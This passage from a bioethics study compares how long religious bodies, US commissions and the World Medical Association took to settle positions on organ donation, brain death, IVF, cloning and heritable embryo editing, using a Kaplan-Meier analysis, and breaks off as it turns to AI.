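Alexis Komor, a scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American university laboratories and that the Columbia team may have broken it. The agreement did not cover China, where researchers had been base editing embryos since 2017. Other scientists accept the experiments but want a firmer barrier to starting pregnancies with edited embryos. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough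 conversations on ethical boundaries*, opposed a ban on work like Egli's and renewed his call for at least a temporary moratorium on heritable use. According to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026), Lainie Friedman Ross, the critic of NRP, and Emily Packard Dawson argued in *JAMA* for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight.

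Both sides can cite progress in somatic treatment. In 2025, doctors used base editing to treat a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder, and The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes the case as a cure. Barrett's side can argue from this that medicine can treat such children after birth. But KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients who recover this way can still pass the mutation to their children, who would need treatment too.

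### The public's view

The public has been more willing than the institutions to accept heritable editing to prevent disease. Thaldar and colleagues collect surveys of public opinion. In a 2018 AP-NORC poll, 71% of Americans favoured using it to prevent an incurable, potentially fatal disease. Across twenty countries surveyed by Pew, a median of 60% supported using it to lower a baby's risk of serious disease, but only 14% supported using it to make a baby more intelligent. In a 2022 South African study, participants who had time to deliberate strongly supported edits to prevent inherited disease, tuberculosis and HIV, and opposed enhancement.

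The South African researchers asked people to assume that the technique was safe and effective. Critics objected, and their objection is fair if anyone uses the study to justify trials now. But the assumption also let participants answer a question that most institutions have avoided, which is whether the technique would be acceptable if it worked safely.

### Whether "not yet" is a settled position

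The advice against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo has not changed since 2015. It has come from the organisers of three summits, the World Medical Association and the gene therapy societies. Governments kept their bans after He Jiankui's experiment, and China made such work a crime. One national council seemed to become more permissive, but it reversed its position within about a year. Under the ten-year rule, a position can count as settled even if its wording is tentative, as the World Medical Association's position on cloning did.

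The case against treating "not yet" as a settled position is that the people who say it agree on very little about what should happen later. Some expect to say yes one day, and others use the phrase because it attracts more signatures than "never". Their conditions have also changed, for example between the summits of 2015 and 2018. If safety is the only stated objection, new evidence can remove it. In *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that ways of reversing an edit already undermine the traditional prohibition. The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab also looked settled while scientists couldn't keep embryos alive that long.

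Britain has already approved a related technique, mitochondrial donation, after first holding back. Doctors replace the faulty mitochondria in a woman's egg, which carry a few genes of their own, with a donor's. Daughters can pass the change on. Parliament legalised the technique in 2015 after years of safety reviews and public consultation, and by July 2025 doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births. The Fiqh Academy prohibited it in 2019, ruling that the donor's contribution confuses lineage.

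It is better to separate two questions. The first is whether anyone may do this now. The Holy See settled its position on this in September 2008 and the Fiqh Academy in November 2013, both before the first embryos were edited, so their waiting time is zero. The Southern Baptists settled theirs in 2006, if their resolution covers heritable editing, as it seems to. On that reading, the panel reached consensus in October 2020, when the World Medical Association became the fourth body to say no. The association's own position cannot count as settled before October 2030. No federal commission has answered the question since CRISPR appeared, and *Splicing Life* urged caution but did not call for a prohibition.

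Most of these bodies have not settled whether heritable editing would be wrong even if it were safe. A safe edit to a couple's own embryo would not change the Vatican's answer. Such an edit would remove both reasons the Fiqh Academy gave in 2013, and the World Medical Association would have to answer a question it has so far left to further research and debate.

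## The waiting times compared

Whether an institution has settled its position on heritable editing, or on any of the other four technologies, depends on the question. This section therefore compares waiting times using one main question for each technology: whether people may donate organs after death, whether a brain-dead patient is dead, whether a married couple may use IVF with their own egg and sperm, whether anyone may create a cloned child, and whether anyone may start a pregnancy with an edited embryo now.

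The table gives the years from each trigger event to each institution's first formal answer, whatever that answer was. If an institution had not answered by 5 December 2026, when observation ends, its cell is open and gives the years from the trigger event to that date.

| Institution | Giving an organ | Brain death | IVF for a married couple | Reproductive cloning | Heritable editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
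| Holy See | 1.4, settled | 32.1, settled | 0.0, settled | 0.0, settled | 0.0, settled |
| International Islamic Fiqh Academy | 33.1, settled | 18.2, settled | 8.2, settled | 0.4, settled | 0.0, settled |
| Chief Rabbinate of Israel | 31.9, settled | 18.2, settled | no position in 48.4, open | no position in 29.8, open | no position in 11.6, open |
| Southern Baptist Convention | 33.5, settled | no position in 58.3, open | 45.9, open | 0.3, settled | 0.0, settled |
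| US federal commission | no position in 72.0, open | 12.9, reopened | 0.8, settled | 0.3, settled | no position in 11.6, open |
| World Medical Association | 32.8, settled | 0.0, settled | 9.2, settled | 0.2, replaced; settled at 8.6 | 5.5, open |

Twenty-four of the thirty cells contain a position, and twenty-two of those positions settled. The World Medical Association's statement on editing is too recent to count as settled, and the Southern Baptist resolution on IVF cannot settle before June 2034. The Association's cloning entry has two numbers because its General Assembly rescinded the temporary resolution of 1997 and adopted the lasting position in 2005.

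Some cells depend on which statement counts as the settled position. The Holy See's wait for IVF is zero because Pius XII addressed it in a 1956 speech. Counting to *Donum Vitae* instead would give 8.6 years. The federal entry on cloning counts to 1997, when the commission recommended a temporary ban. Counting to 2002, when the next commission recommended a permanent one, would give 5.4 years. Neither change would move the median or quartiles reported below by more than a tenth of a year.

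The Chief Rabbinate's 1986 decision fills two cells, one for organs and one for brain death. On organs it was a conditional yes, since the Chief Rabbinate Council's *Heart Transplants in Israel* (1986) prohibited heart transplants in the country until hospitals accepted the council's terms. In September 2009, the council's *Cerebro-Respiratory Death and Organ Donation for Transplantation* (2009) acknowledged the developments since 1986 and certified the new brain death law, so the original position stood.

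### Why a plain average misleads

The twenty-two settled waits average 11.0 years, and their median is 4.8. Both figures are too low because they leave out the institutions that have waited longest. They exclude the federal commissions' seventy-two years without a position on organ donation but include the two weeks by which one of those commissions missed its cloning deadline.

If we instead count the eight unsettled institutions as having settled on the last day for which there is information, the average rises to 17.5 years. That average is still too low, because those waits have not ended, and it would rise every year even if no institution did anything.

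Averages also make the waits for newer technologies look too short. Edited embryos have existed for less than twelve years, so nobody can have waited thirty-three years to rule on them. A fair method has to count each censored case, where no position has been settled yet, as a wait of at least its length so far, without guessing when it will end.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

The statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published such a method in 1958. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Each case counts among those still waiting for as long as anybody can observe it, and then leaves the count without being treated as settled. The formula is

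S(t) = product of (1 − d/n), over every time up to t at which a position appears.

S(t) is the estimated share of institutions that still have no settled position t years after the trigger. At each time, n is the number of institutions still waiting just before that time, and d is the number that settle at that time.

At time zero, six of the thirty cells settled. Five of these positions came before their trigger, and the World Medical Association adopted its declaration on death on the day the Harvard report came out. S is therefore 1 − 6/30, or 0.800. At 0.3 years, two of the remaining twenty-four settled, so S becomes 0.800 × 22/24, or 0.733.

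The first censored case, the World Medical Association's position on editing, drops out of the count at 5.5 years. That leaves eighteen cells instead of nineteen when the next position settles at 8.2 years, so each settlement from then on lowers the curve slightly more than it would have if the case had stayed in.

| Years after trigger | Still waiting (n) | Settling (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
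| 0.0 | 30 | 6 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 24 | 2 | 0.917 | 0.733 |
| 0.4 | 22 | 1 | 0.955 | 0.700 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 1 | 0.952 | 0.667 |
| 1.4 | 20 | 1 | 0.950 | 0.633 |
| 8.2 | 18 | 1 | 0.944 | 0.598 |
| 8.6 | 17 | 1 | 0.941 | 0.563 |
| 9.2 | 16 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.528 |
| 12.9 | 13 | 1 | 0.923 | 0.487 |
| 18.2 | 12 | 2 | 0.833 | 0.406 |
| 31.9 | 9 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.361 |
| 32.1 | 8 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.316 |
| 32.8 | 7 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.271 |
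| 33.1 | 6 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.226 |
| 33.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.180 |

The median waiting time, the first time at which S falls to one half or below, is 12.9 years. A quarter of the cells had settled by 0.3 years and three quarters by 33.1 years. About 18% had not settled after 33.5 years, and the estimate stays at that level because none of the four remaining cells has settled since.

The median wait is 12.9 years, but there is no typical wait. Eleven of the twenty-two settled positions came within a year and a half of the trigger, five took more than thirty-one years, and only six fall in between. Greenwood's formula, the standard one for the uncertainty of the curve, gives a 95% interval for the median of roughly 0.8 to 32.1 years, which covers most of the table.

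### Technology by technology

The same calculation for each column gives a median wait of 32.8 years for organ donation, 18.2 for brain death, 8.2 for IVF, 0.3 for cloning and zero for heritable editing. The institutions appear to have become faster with each new technology.

For the first three columns, that pattern is mostly an artifact of the starting dates. Nine of the twenty-two settled positions date from between October 1986 and June 1988. In those months the Islamic academy ruled on brain death, IVF and organs, the Chief Rabbinate on heart transplants and brain death, the World Medical Association on organs and IVF, the Southern Baptists on organs, and the Vatican on cloning. Eight of the nine answered questions that had arisen in 1954, 1968 or 1978, so their waits were about thirty-three, eighteen, and eight or nine years respectively.

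Cloning is different, as it came after the burst. Four of the six institutions took a first position within five months of Dolly, and the Vatican already had one. The editing column shows anticipation more than speed, since three institutions had taken a position before the first experiment and only one has done so since.

### What changes when the choices change

Each row below changes one choice and leaves everything else as it was.

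| Change | Median, years | Middle half, years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 0.3 to 33.1 |
| Organ clock starts with the first heart transplant, December 1967 | 12.9 | 0.3 to 20.5 |
| Editing clock starts with the first edited children, November 2018 | 12.9 | 0.3 to 33.1 |
| A position settles after five years instead of ten | 9.2 | 0.3 to 33.1 |
| First positions count, settled or not | 9.2 | 0.3 to 33.1 |
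| Institutions enter the count only once they exist | 8.6 | 0.3 to 32.8 |
| World Medical Association's position on death dates from 1983 | 15.2 | 0.4 to 33.1 |
| One chief rabbi's speech on cloning counts as the Rabbinate's position | 9.2 | 0.3 to 32.8 |
| The five answers that came before their trigger drop out | 18.2 | 8.2 to 33.5 |

Changing the trigger dates matters less than one might expect. Counting the organ transplant waits from 1967 shortens four long ones, but these were already above the median. It does lower the upper quartile from 33.1 years to 20.5.

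Two more cells count as settled under the five-year test. One is the World Medical Association's position on editing, which seems reasonable. The other is its 1997 cloning resolution, which it rescinded after eight years, and this is a good reason to keep the longer test. The median wait for a first position is also 9.2 years. The gap between first and settled positions is small in this record because nearly every institution that took a position kept it.

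#### Late entry

The long waits include years before the Islamic academy began work in 1983 and before the first federal commission of 1974.

Statisticians call this late entry. The usual correction still measures waits from the original starting date but counts an institution in n only once it exists. The Islamic academy then joins the brain death count about fifteen years after the Harvard report, and the federal commission about six years after it. Five cells join late, and the median falls from 12.9 to 8.6 years.

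A simpler correction counts the academy's waiting times from 1983. This cuts the wait on brain death from 18.2 years to about three, and the wait on organs from 33.1 years to between four and five. Applied to the academy alone, the correction also gives a median of 8.6 years. It is fair for measuring how long an institution takes to decide, but the original 18.2 years is a better measure for people who needed a ruling earlier, such as a Muslim family with a relative in intensive care in 1975.

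#### Single cells that move the median

The World Medical Association's waiting time of zero for brain death is the most doubtful entry in the table. *The Declaration of Sydney on human death* (2007) confirms that the assembly met on 5 August 1968, the day the Harvard report appeared. But Time's *Thanatology* called the declaration tentative and reported that the delegates could not agree on a precise definition of death and planned to reconsider the text in detail the next year. The median rises to 15.2 years if the position is dated from 1983, when delegates added the loss of all brain functions to the *WMA Declaration of Sydney on the Determination of Death* (1968).

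The Chief Rabbinate's silences are also debatable, because its chief rabbis did speak publicly. *Jews, Muslims at one on cloning* (Comerford, 1997) reported that Chief Rabbi Lau told a conference within two weeks of Dolly's announcement that Jewish law prohibited cloning living creatures. Counting that one speech as the Rabbinate's position lowers the median to 9.2.

IVF shows why such speeches should not be counted. The Southern Israelite's *Jewish test-tube babies a 'no-no'* (1978) reported that after Louise Brown's birth the Ashkenazi chief rabbi, Shlomo Goren, called laboratory conception contrary to the Torah's principles. His Sephardi colleague, Ovadia Yosef, accepted it when the husband supplied the sperm and the woman had no other way to conceive. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Yosef Rules on Test Tube Baby* reported both views. If speeches counted, the Rabbinate would have taken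 two opposite positions almost at once.

The last row of the table excludes cases in which an institution had already ruled, to show how long institutions take when they have no existing position on a technology. Without those cases, the median wait is 18.2 years, and the quickest quarter of waits last up to 8.2 years.

### Religious bodies, commissions and professional societies

The World Medical Association has the shortest median wait for a settled position, at 9.2 years, compared with 12.9 for the federal commissions and 18.2 for the four religious bodies together. If the wait is measured to the first position instead, the Association's median falls to 5.5 years and the others do not change.

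Accounting for late entry reverses the ranking. The commissions' median wait drops to 0.8 years, because their long wait on brain death no longer has so much weight among their five cells, and the religious bodies' median drops to 8.2. The World Medical Association's stays at 9.2, so it goes from the shortest median to the longest. The ranking depends so much on this technical choice that it is not evidence that one type of institution is faster than another.

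Waiting times differ more among the religious bodies than between the three types of body. The median is zero for the Holy See, 8.2 for the Islamic academy, 31.9 for the Chief Rabbinate and 33.5 for the Southern Baptists, and a single average for religious bodies would hide these differences.

The number of questions each body has answered is a more reliable basis for comparison. The Holy See, the Islamic academy and the World Medical Association have taken a position on all five. The Southern Baptists have answered four, the federal commissions three and the Chief Rabbinate two. The commissions answered quickly, and even their slowest answer, on the definition of death, came before that of any religious body on the panel. But they are unlikely to answer the other two questions, since no commission has sat since 2017.

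Evidence from professional societies outside the panel suggests that specialist bodies settle positions sooner than general associations. *Human Germline Genome Editing* (Ormond, Mortlock et al., 2017) sets out a position that the American Society of Human Genetics approved in March 2017, less than two years after the first edited embryos. The World Medical Association took five and a half years. The genetics society still consulted widely, with representatives of British, Canadian and international genetics organisations in its working group.

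### How much thirty cells can support

Thirty cells is a small number, and the twenty-two settled positions among them come from nineteen separate occasions. The Islamic academy ruled on brain death and IVF at one session, the Chief Rabbinate answered two questions in one document, and the World Medical Association adopted its positions on organs and IVF at one assembly.

The institutions also read each other, or drew on the same advisers. The Southern Baptist Convention's June 1997 resolution on cloning mentioned the federal commission's inquiry. Its 2006 resolution, *On Human Species Altering Technologies*, quotes the Oviedo Convention's ban on changing descendants' genes. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy prepared its rulings on both cloning and genetics at symposia with the same Kuwaiti medical organisation. Greenwood's formula assumes independent cases, so the true uncertainty is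 wider than 0.8 to 32.1 years.

The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that censored institutions would settle at the same rate as those still under observation. This is hard to believe of the Chief Rabbinate, which accounts for three of the eight censored cells and may never rule on them, and harder still of the federal commissions. If some institutions will never settle, a median describes them badly, and the 18% at the end of the curve is more useful.

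Hand coding adds errors that no formula captures, because someone had to decide for each cell which text was the first formal answer and whether a later one materially changed it. The choice of headline question matters as much. If the first column were about living donors, the Holy See's wait would be up to thirty-six years instead of 1.4.

A larger dataset would help, but published surveys of biomedical law mostly count the countries that have a rule without recording how long each took to adopt it. The Oviedo Convention allows one rough check. It opened for signature in April 1997. The Southern Baptist resolution of June 2006 reports eighteen ratifications, and the Andorno and colleagues statement of January 2020 reports twenty-nine. The Council of Europe had 47 member states, so ratifications passed half the membership between nine and twenty-three years after the treaty opened. The panel's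 median of 12.9 years falls inside that range. The comparison is loose because ratification needs a parliament's approval and some governments stayed out for reasons unrelated to gene editing.

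## Why some positions settled in months and others took decades

Most of the panel's quick decisions were prohibitions. Of the twenty-two settled positions, eleven came within a year and a half of the trigger event, and eight of those prohibited IVF, cloning a child or starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Ten of the eleven slower positions were permissions, counting conditional approval as permission. The median time from trigger event to settled position was zero years for prohibitions and 18.2 years for permissions.

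Prohibitions may have settled faster partly because they are easier to write. An institution that forbids cloning needs no further rules, while one that permits organ donation has to decide who may consent and how doctors establish death. But seven of the eight quick prohibitions concern cloning and gene editing, so the pattern could equally be due to something about those two technologies. The cases support some of the eight plausible causes of early or late settlement better than others.

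### Doctrine and demand

An institution can answer quickly if its older doctrine already implies the answer. Pius XII had rejected artificial insemination in 1949, so in 1956 he could dismiss IVF in one sentence. The Fiqh Academy banned cloning in four months by extending the parentage rules it had set for IVF.

Doctrine did not speed agreement when it supported two answers. Rabbis on both sides of the dispute over brain death relied on the same Talmudic passage about a collapsed building. The Fiqh Academy and the Muslim World League's academy drew on the same classical jurists and reached different conclusions a year apart. Doctrine could also cause delay when it implied an answer people did not want to accept. Catholic moralists spent years looking for a way around the principle of totality, which seemed to forbid living donors.

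Other positions came about because someone needed a ruling before they could act. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel argue in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (2022) that uncertainty begins with the people who must decide whether to use a technology. They quote the neurologist C. Miller Fisher, who said of the comatose patients he saw in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957, anaesthetists took their questions about such patients to Pius XII.

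When asked how to define death, the pope left the question to doctors. Two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his speech. One reported that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep a patient on artificial support alive, and the other that they could withdraw the support. The Holy See took almost forty-three more years to reach a position on brain death.

Two US commissions provide better evidence that demand for an answer matters. In 1997 President Clinton gave his commission ninety days to report on cloning, and it did so in fifteen weeks. President Obama's commission was still active when scientists in China reported editing human embryos in April 2015, but it received no such request and closed in 2017 without taking a position on heritable editing.

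People rarely ask an institution for approval they don't need. American IVF clinics were privately funded, and Southern Baptist couples could use them for decades before the Alabama court ruling pushed the Convention to address IVF. This may also explain why the Chief Rabbinate never ruled on IVF, since individual rabbis had already given Israeli couples the answers they needed.

### Standing bodies and deadlines

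Much of the delay before the Fiqh Academy ruled on brain death occurred because the academy did not yet exist. Closing an institution can also delay decisions. After the US government let its Ethics Advisory Board lapse in 1980, it could not approve any IVF research for thirteen years.

But a permanent body is not necessarily quick. The Chief Rabbinate has existed throughout and has answered two of the five questions. In *Bioethics Commissions*, Gray (1995) surveyed former members and staff of the first two US commissions, both of which he had worked for. The first commission had only four months to report on fetal research, and its members disagreed deeply about abortion. They met for two days every month, had dinner together on the first evening, and produced a report that eleven of Gray's twelve respondents said had a critical effect on public policy.

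The same commission also had to write about freedom of information and the delivery of health services. Neither its members nor its staff director cared much about these subjects, and most of Gray's respondents had little good to say about the results. The respondents were few and were judging their own work, but a deadline and interested members still seem to matter more than permanence.

### Events and patients

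When scientists announced Dolly, institutions could condemn human cloning without condemning anyone in particular, because nobody had a cloned child or was waiting for one, and no clinic offered one. Louise Brown's birth was just as vivid, but she was healthy and her parents were grateful. Cardinal Luciani defended the Church's rule but would not condemn the parents. He Jiankui had few defenders, and the organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned his experiment within days.

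A vivid event led to statements more readily than to binding rules. The Hong Kong organisers also moved closer to permitting trials, and the World Medical Association took almost two more years to adopt its statement on genome editing. Governments at the United Nations failed to write a treaty against reproductive cloning, even though it had no users to protect.

Institutions find it harder to reject a technology that visibly helps particular patients. Four of the panel's bodies took positions on organ donation within twenty months, after ciclosporin had made transplantation a treatment for many more people. British MPs voted for embryo research in 1990, just after news of the first pregnancies from embryos tested for inherited disease. Alabama's legislators took less than three weeks to protect IVF clinics.

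Visible benefits did little to change the positions of institutions with firm doctrine. The Holy See still opposes IVF, even after millions of children have been born through it. Benefits that scientists only hope for seem to persuade less than visible ones. The Baker Institute's *Politics and Policies Guiding Human Embryo Research in the United States* (2019) describes how scientists first grew human embryonic stem cells in 1998, from embryos five or six days old, and hoped to use them to replace damaged tissue. The Southern Baptists condemned research that destroys embryos in June 1999.

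### Narrowing the question

Institutions often agreed sooner when they split one question into several. Clinton's commission set aside the question of cloning embryos for research and agreed on a position about cloning children. Similarly, according to Langlois, governments at UNESCO could not agree on sex selection, gene therapy or stem cells, so they left all three out of their 2005 declaration on bioethics.

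But splitting a question can fail, because people may refuse to settle the easy half if they think this concedes the hard half, as happened with cloning at the United Nations. Splitting the question also didn't help UNESCO's experts in 2011.

A bright line also helps by assuring people who accept a practice with misgivings that it will stop somewhere. Franklin found that Mary Warnock privately had no objection to embryo experiments at any stage, but the committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, thought Warnock recognised that public feeling required a limit. Warnock saw no point in recommending legislation that "could never in any conceivable circumstances be carried through Parliament" (quoted in Baker Institute, 2019).

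Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, calls the 14-day rule a compromise that gave each side part of what it wanted. That overstates what opponents received, because only people who already accepted some embryo research agreed on the rule. But it was much easier to apply than the "broad societal consensus" that the summit organisers required for heritable editing in 2015, since nobody can say exactly when a society has reached one.

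The last way to narrow a question is to agree on a conclusion without agreeing on the reasons for it. Benjamin distinguishes this, which the philosopher John Rawls called overlapping consensus, from complete consensus, in which people also share the reasons. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin saw overlapping consensus while working for the first US commission. Its members could settle quite detailed recommendations, he wrote, but "they could not agree why they agreed about it".

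Moreno wrote a book about consensus in ethics commissions, *Deciding Together* (1995). In a later encyclopedia entry, *Consensus, Role and Authority of*, he argues that superficial agreement is often adequate, and that a group that tries for deeper agreement and fails may lose its solidarity. He also distinguishes consensus, which people reach when they arrive puzzled and work out an answer together, from compromise, which they reach when they arrive with principles to defend.

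Both distinctions fit the record well. Few people in 1997 had a settled view on cloning children, and Clinton's commissioners soon agreed that it was too dangerous. But many people had fixed views on embryos, and that debate reached a compromise at best. There was a similar choice in the debate over brain death. Clinton describes how the philosopher Richard Roelofs separated whether brain death really is a kind of death from whether doctors should treat it as one. The President's Commission answered only the practical question.

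Leaving out the reasons for a position helps a body whose members hold different moral views, but it does little for a church with one doctrine. The Vatican gave its full reasoning in *Donum Vitae*, and the position has stood for thirty-nine years.

Silence can also favor one side. The New Atlantis' *On Bioethics in Public* reports the sociologist John Evans's argument that from the mid-1970s US commissions stopped debating which goals were right and debated only the means to them. Evans thinks the change was deliberate and meant to protect scientists from public oversight. The 1997 cloning report partly supports him. The commissioners left private research on cloned embryos alone, but they recommended banning the creation of a cloned child, which did not protect the scientists who wanted to try it.

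### How norms spread between institutions

These causes operate within one institution or commission, but norms also spread from one government to the next. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides this process into three stages. First, campaigners persuade a few governments. Once about a third of all states have accepted the norm, others follow quickly, even without pressure at home, because their leaders want approval and legitimacy. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. The paper's main example is women's suffrage, which twenty states adopted between 1848 and 1930 and about forty-eight more adopted in the next twenty years.

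Ratification of the Oviedo Convention slowed after the supposed tipping point. By June 2006 more than a third of the Council of Europe's members had ratified it, at a rate of about two a year. From then until January 2020 the rate was less than one a year.

Finnemore and Sikkink could reply that a third of states is rarely enough without those that matter most to the norm's purpose, and Britain and Germany never signed. That is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because it has no rule for identifying those states in advance.

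The theory also does not easily explain cloning, on which most of the panel reached the same position in four months without a long campaign. Imitation does not explain why so many positions date from 1986 to 1988, when the Fiqh Academy and the World Medical Association accepted IVF and the Vatican rejected it.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that successful norms tend to be clear and to resemble older norms. They also cite research suggesting that norms spread well when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm that has an obvious cause. The bans on selling organs and cloning children fit this description, but research cloning does not, because institutions disagree about whether an embryo is a vulnerable person.

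According to the philosophical account in *Socially Disruptive Technologies*, such disputes persist because inquiry advances only if people already make similar judgments on basic matters. Otherwise, they are left debating fundamentals. The dispute over embryos has looked like this since the 1980s.

### How technology changes morality

The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues see morality as mostly a matter of routine. A new technology upsets a routine, people argue openly about what they used to take for granted, and if they find a new answer, it becomes the next routine. Organ donation roughly followed this pattern in many countries.

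Nickel and colleagues object that people can be deeply unsettled before any routine has changed. Cloning supports this, since the whole dispute took place without a cloned child. They think the disruption is uncertainty about which moral concepts apply, such as whether "dead" describes a patient whose heart is beating. People then search together for an answer that fits. In the cases Nickel and colleagues studied, this search began up to several years after the technology appeared and eventually ended, even where the public controversy continued.

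Brain death fits that description, but it can't test the theory because Nickel and colleagues based the theory on it, along with the home pregnancy test and the contraceptive pill. IVF fits less well, since Pius XII ruled on it long before it had any users. But Nickel and colleagues also observe that people far from the users tend to take positions instead of working out what to do. This describes the panel's quick prohibitions fairly well and suggests that the slow permissions involved more moral inquiry.

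Robert Baker, a historian and philosopher of medical ethics, puts more weight on individuals. He compares moral change to the scientific revolutions described by Thomas Kuhn, in which one framework replaces another. In a moral revolution, dissidents set out to replace the accepted morality. Reformers also act deliberately but keep the framework, while moral drift is unintended. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Moral Revolution, Moral Reform and Moral Drift* (2020) lists the end of duelling and the acceptance of dissection among Baker's examples.

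The British campaign for embryo research between 1985 and 1990 looks like reform, while the public's growing acceptance of IVF looks more like drift. Of the cases in the record, brain death comes closest to a revolution, but Henry Beecher and his committee were senior Harvard professors, not dissidents.

Nickel and colleagues also think Baker neglects technology. They point out that one of his cases, the campaign for women's public lavatories in Victorian Britain, also depended on the flush toilet. The history of organ transplantation supports their view. Bert Cunningham and Gerald Kelly had worked out arguments for living donation by the 1950s, but most of the panel ruled on organs only after ciclosporin became available.

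### Why countries regulated embryo research at different times

National laws are another test, because countries faced the same science at the same time. Britain and Germany both appointed expert groups in the first half of the 1980s and passed laws in 1990. Britain allowed research on embryos up to fourteen days after fertilisation, and Germany banned research that destroys them. The US Ethics Advisory Board gave its answer five years before the Warnock report, but the United States still has no comprehensive law.

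Franklin thinks British law has lasted because, unlike Germany's, it does not rest on an absolute principle. She cites a 2018 comparison of the three countries by Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, who found that controversial research had gone "markedly more smoothly" in Britain. British regulators consulted the public extensively before each new step, including research cloning and mitochondrial donation.

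This helps explain what happened after 1990, but not the timing, since Germany legislated just as quickly on the opposite principle. The timing seems to have depended less on the content of the advice than on whether anyone in government needed it. The British and German governments wanted a law and brought one to a vote, whereas the US department ignored the advice it had asked for and let its advisers go.

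### Early agreement and later reopening

If avoiding a hard question makes agreement easier, it might also make the agreement less stable. Benjamin's account of compromise implies this, because people who compromise keep their original views and may reopen the matter later. The US death statute, the 14-day rule and the cloning bans can each be used to test this idea.

State legislatures widely adopted the Uniform Determination of Death Act after its drafters declined to explain why the loss of brain function is death. Gray asked fourteen former members and staff of the President's Commission about its report, *Defining Death*. Thirteen said it had a critical impact on public policy, but only six said it had significantly influenced thinking in bioethics. One former staff member recalled that the commission meant to uphold the emerging consensus "whether or not it had any theoretical basis".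 When the drafting body reopened the Act decades later, the people revising it disagreed over the question the original drafters had left unanswered.

The same commission also influenced policy without staying silent. Its 1983 report on ending life support was just as influential, and respondents praised its clarity and depth. But hospitals and courts could adopt that reasoning piece by piece, whereas the death statute needed identical wording in every state.

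The people involved in the 14-day rule saw from the beginning that new technology could undermine it. A 1983 briefing paper, which Franklin quotes, warned the Warnock committee that "a breakthrough in technology" could overturn the reasons for any cut-off. Croft later recalled that justifying fourteen days was "a bit tortuous", because "some clever person" might one day keep embryos alive for longer. Scientists later came close to doing so, which reopened debate over the rule. Franklin argues that laws last only if people can change them, so an arbitrary line that Parliament can move may work better than one presented as a fact of nature.

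The cloning bans do not fit the pattern. Clinton's commission left the moral objections undecided, one of the clearest cases in the record of avoiding the hard question. Yet the federal position and the World Medical Association's both later became firmer. None of the panel's institutions reconsidered, even after scientists in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018.

A gap in the reasoning therefore led to a position being reopened only when new facts made the unanswered question practical and somebody wanted a different answer. Philosophers had complained about the death statute since 1981 without much effect. The review of the statute came after families went to court and doctors acknowledged that their tests did not match the law. The 14-day rule came under pressure once scientists could grow embryos for nearly that long. Few people want to clone a child, so nobody has had much reason to test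 the cloning bans.

Nickel (2020), in *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, describes Baker's idea of moral disruption, in which a technology undermines an old norm without clearly producing a new one. Normothermic regional perfusion has done this to the rule on when a stopped heart counts as death.

Some bodies have also reversed positions for which they gave full reasons. The Jehovah's Witnesses gave a religious reason for condemning transplants in 1967 and dropped the condemnation in 1980. The Muslim World League's academy withdrew its permission for a second wife to carry an embryo after one year. Among the panel's twenty-two settled positions, only the federal one on brain death has reopened, and a single case cannot establish a general trade-off. The 1980 brain-death wording and Britain's 14-day limit are both still law, so it would be too strong to say that either has failed.

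### What five technologies can and cannot separate

Five technologies are too few to separate the effects of eight causes. Organ transplantation, brain death and IVF all had patients and users, arose before at least one of the panel's six bodies existed, and mostly ended in permission. Cloning and heritable editing had almost no users, arose when all six bodies existed, and mostly ended in prohibition. The quick answers could therefore be explained equally well by the absence of users or by the newer institutions. Counting each institution's position on each technology separately gives thirty cases instead of five, but this does not solve the problem, because all six institutions faced the same circumstances for a given technology.

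Reproductive and research cloning make a more useful comparison because they involved the same technique, event and institutions. The panel agreed on reproductive cloning in four months but has never agreed on research cloning, so the date, the drama of Dolly and the existence of standing bodies can't be enough to produce agreement. Research cloning differed because it offered hope to patients and destroyed embryos, but the comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

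Comparing the two US commissions isolates the effect of a request fairly well, although in 2015 nobody had yet announced an edited child. The two Muslim academies show that bodies with shared doctrine can reach different answers. The best-supported explanation for a fast settlement is that someone in authority needed an answer, and the best-supported explanation for a quick prohibition is that nobody was using the technology. A body able to rule is necessary but not sufficient. The evidence for the effect of bright lines is the weakest, because almost all of it comes from the 14-day rule.

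Mitochondrial donation comes closest to a test of whether patients can overcome a ban on heritable change. British families with a known disease wanted it, and Parliament approved it in 2015 while keeping its ban on editing the nuclear DNA of embryos meant for pregnancy. But supporters had also persuaded Parliament to treat donation and editing as separate questions, so it is unclear whether Parliament approved donation because of the patients or because of that separation.

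## What the same institutions have said about AI

AI raises several moral questions at once, as cloning did, and institutions have answered some of them much sooner than others. They include who is responsible when professionals use AI, whether a machine may decide to kill, whether an AI could have moral status (interests that count for their own sake), and whether anyone should build systems more capable than humans. ChatGPT was released only four years ago, so no answer adopted since then has had time to settle.

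An answer decides a case if a hospital, an army or a court could read it and know what to do. A general principle is too broad for that, since nearly everyone agrees that AI should serve human dignity, including people who disagree about a particular drone or diagnosis.

### Principles from before ChatGPT

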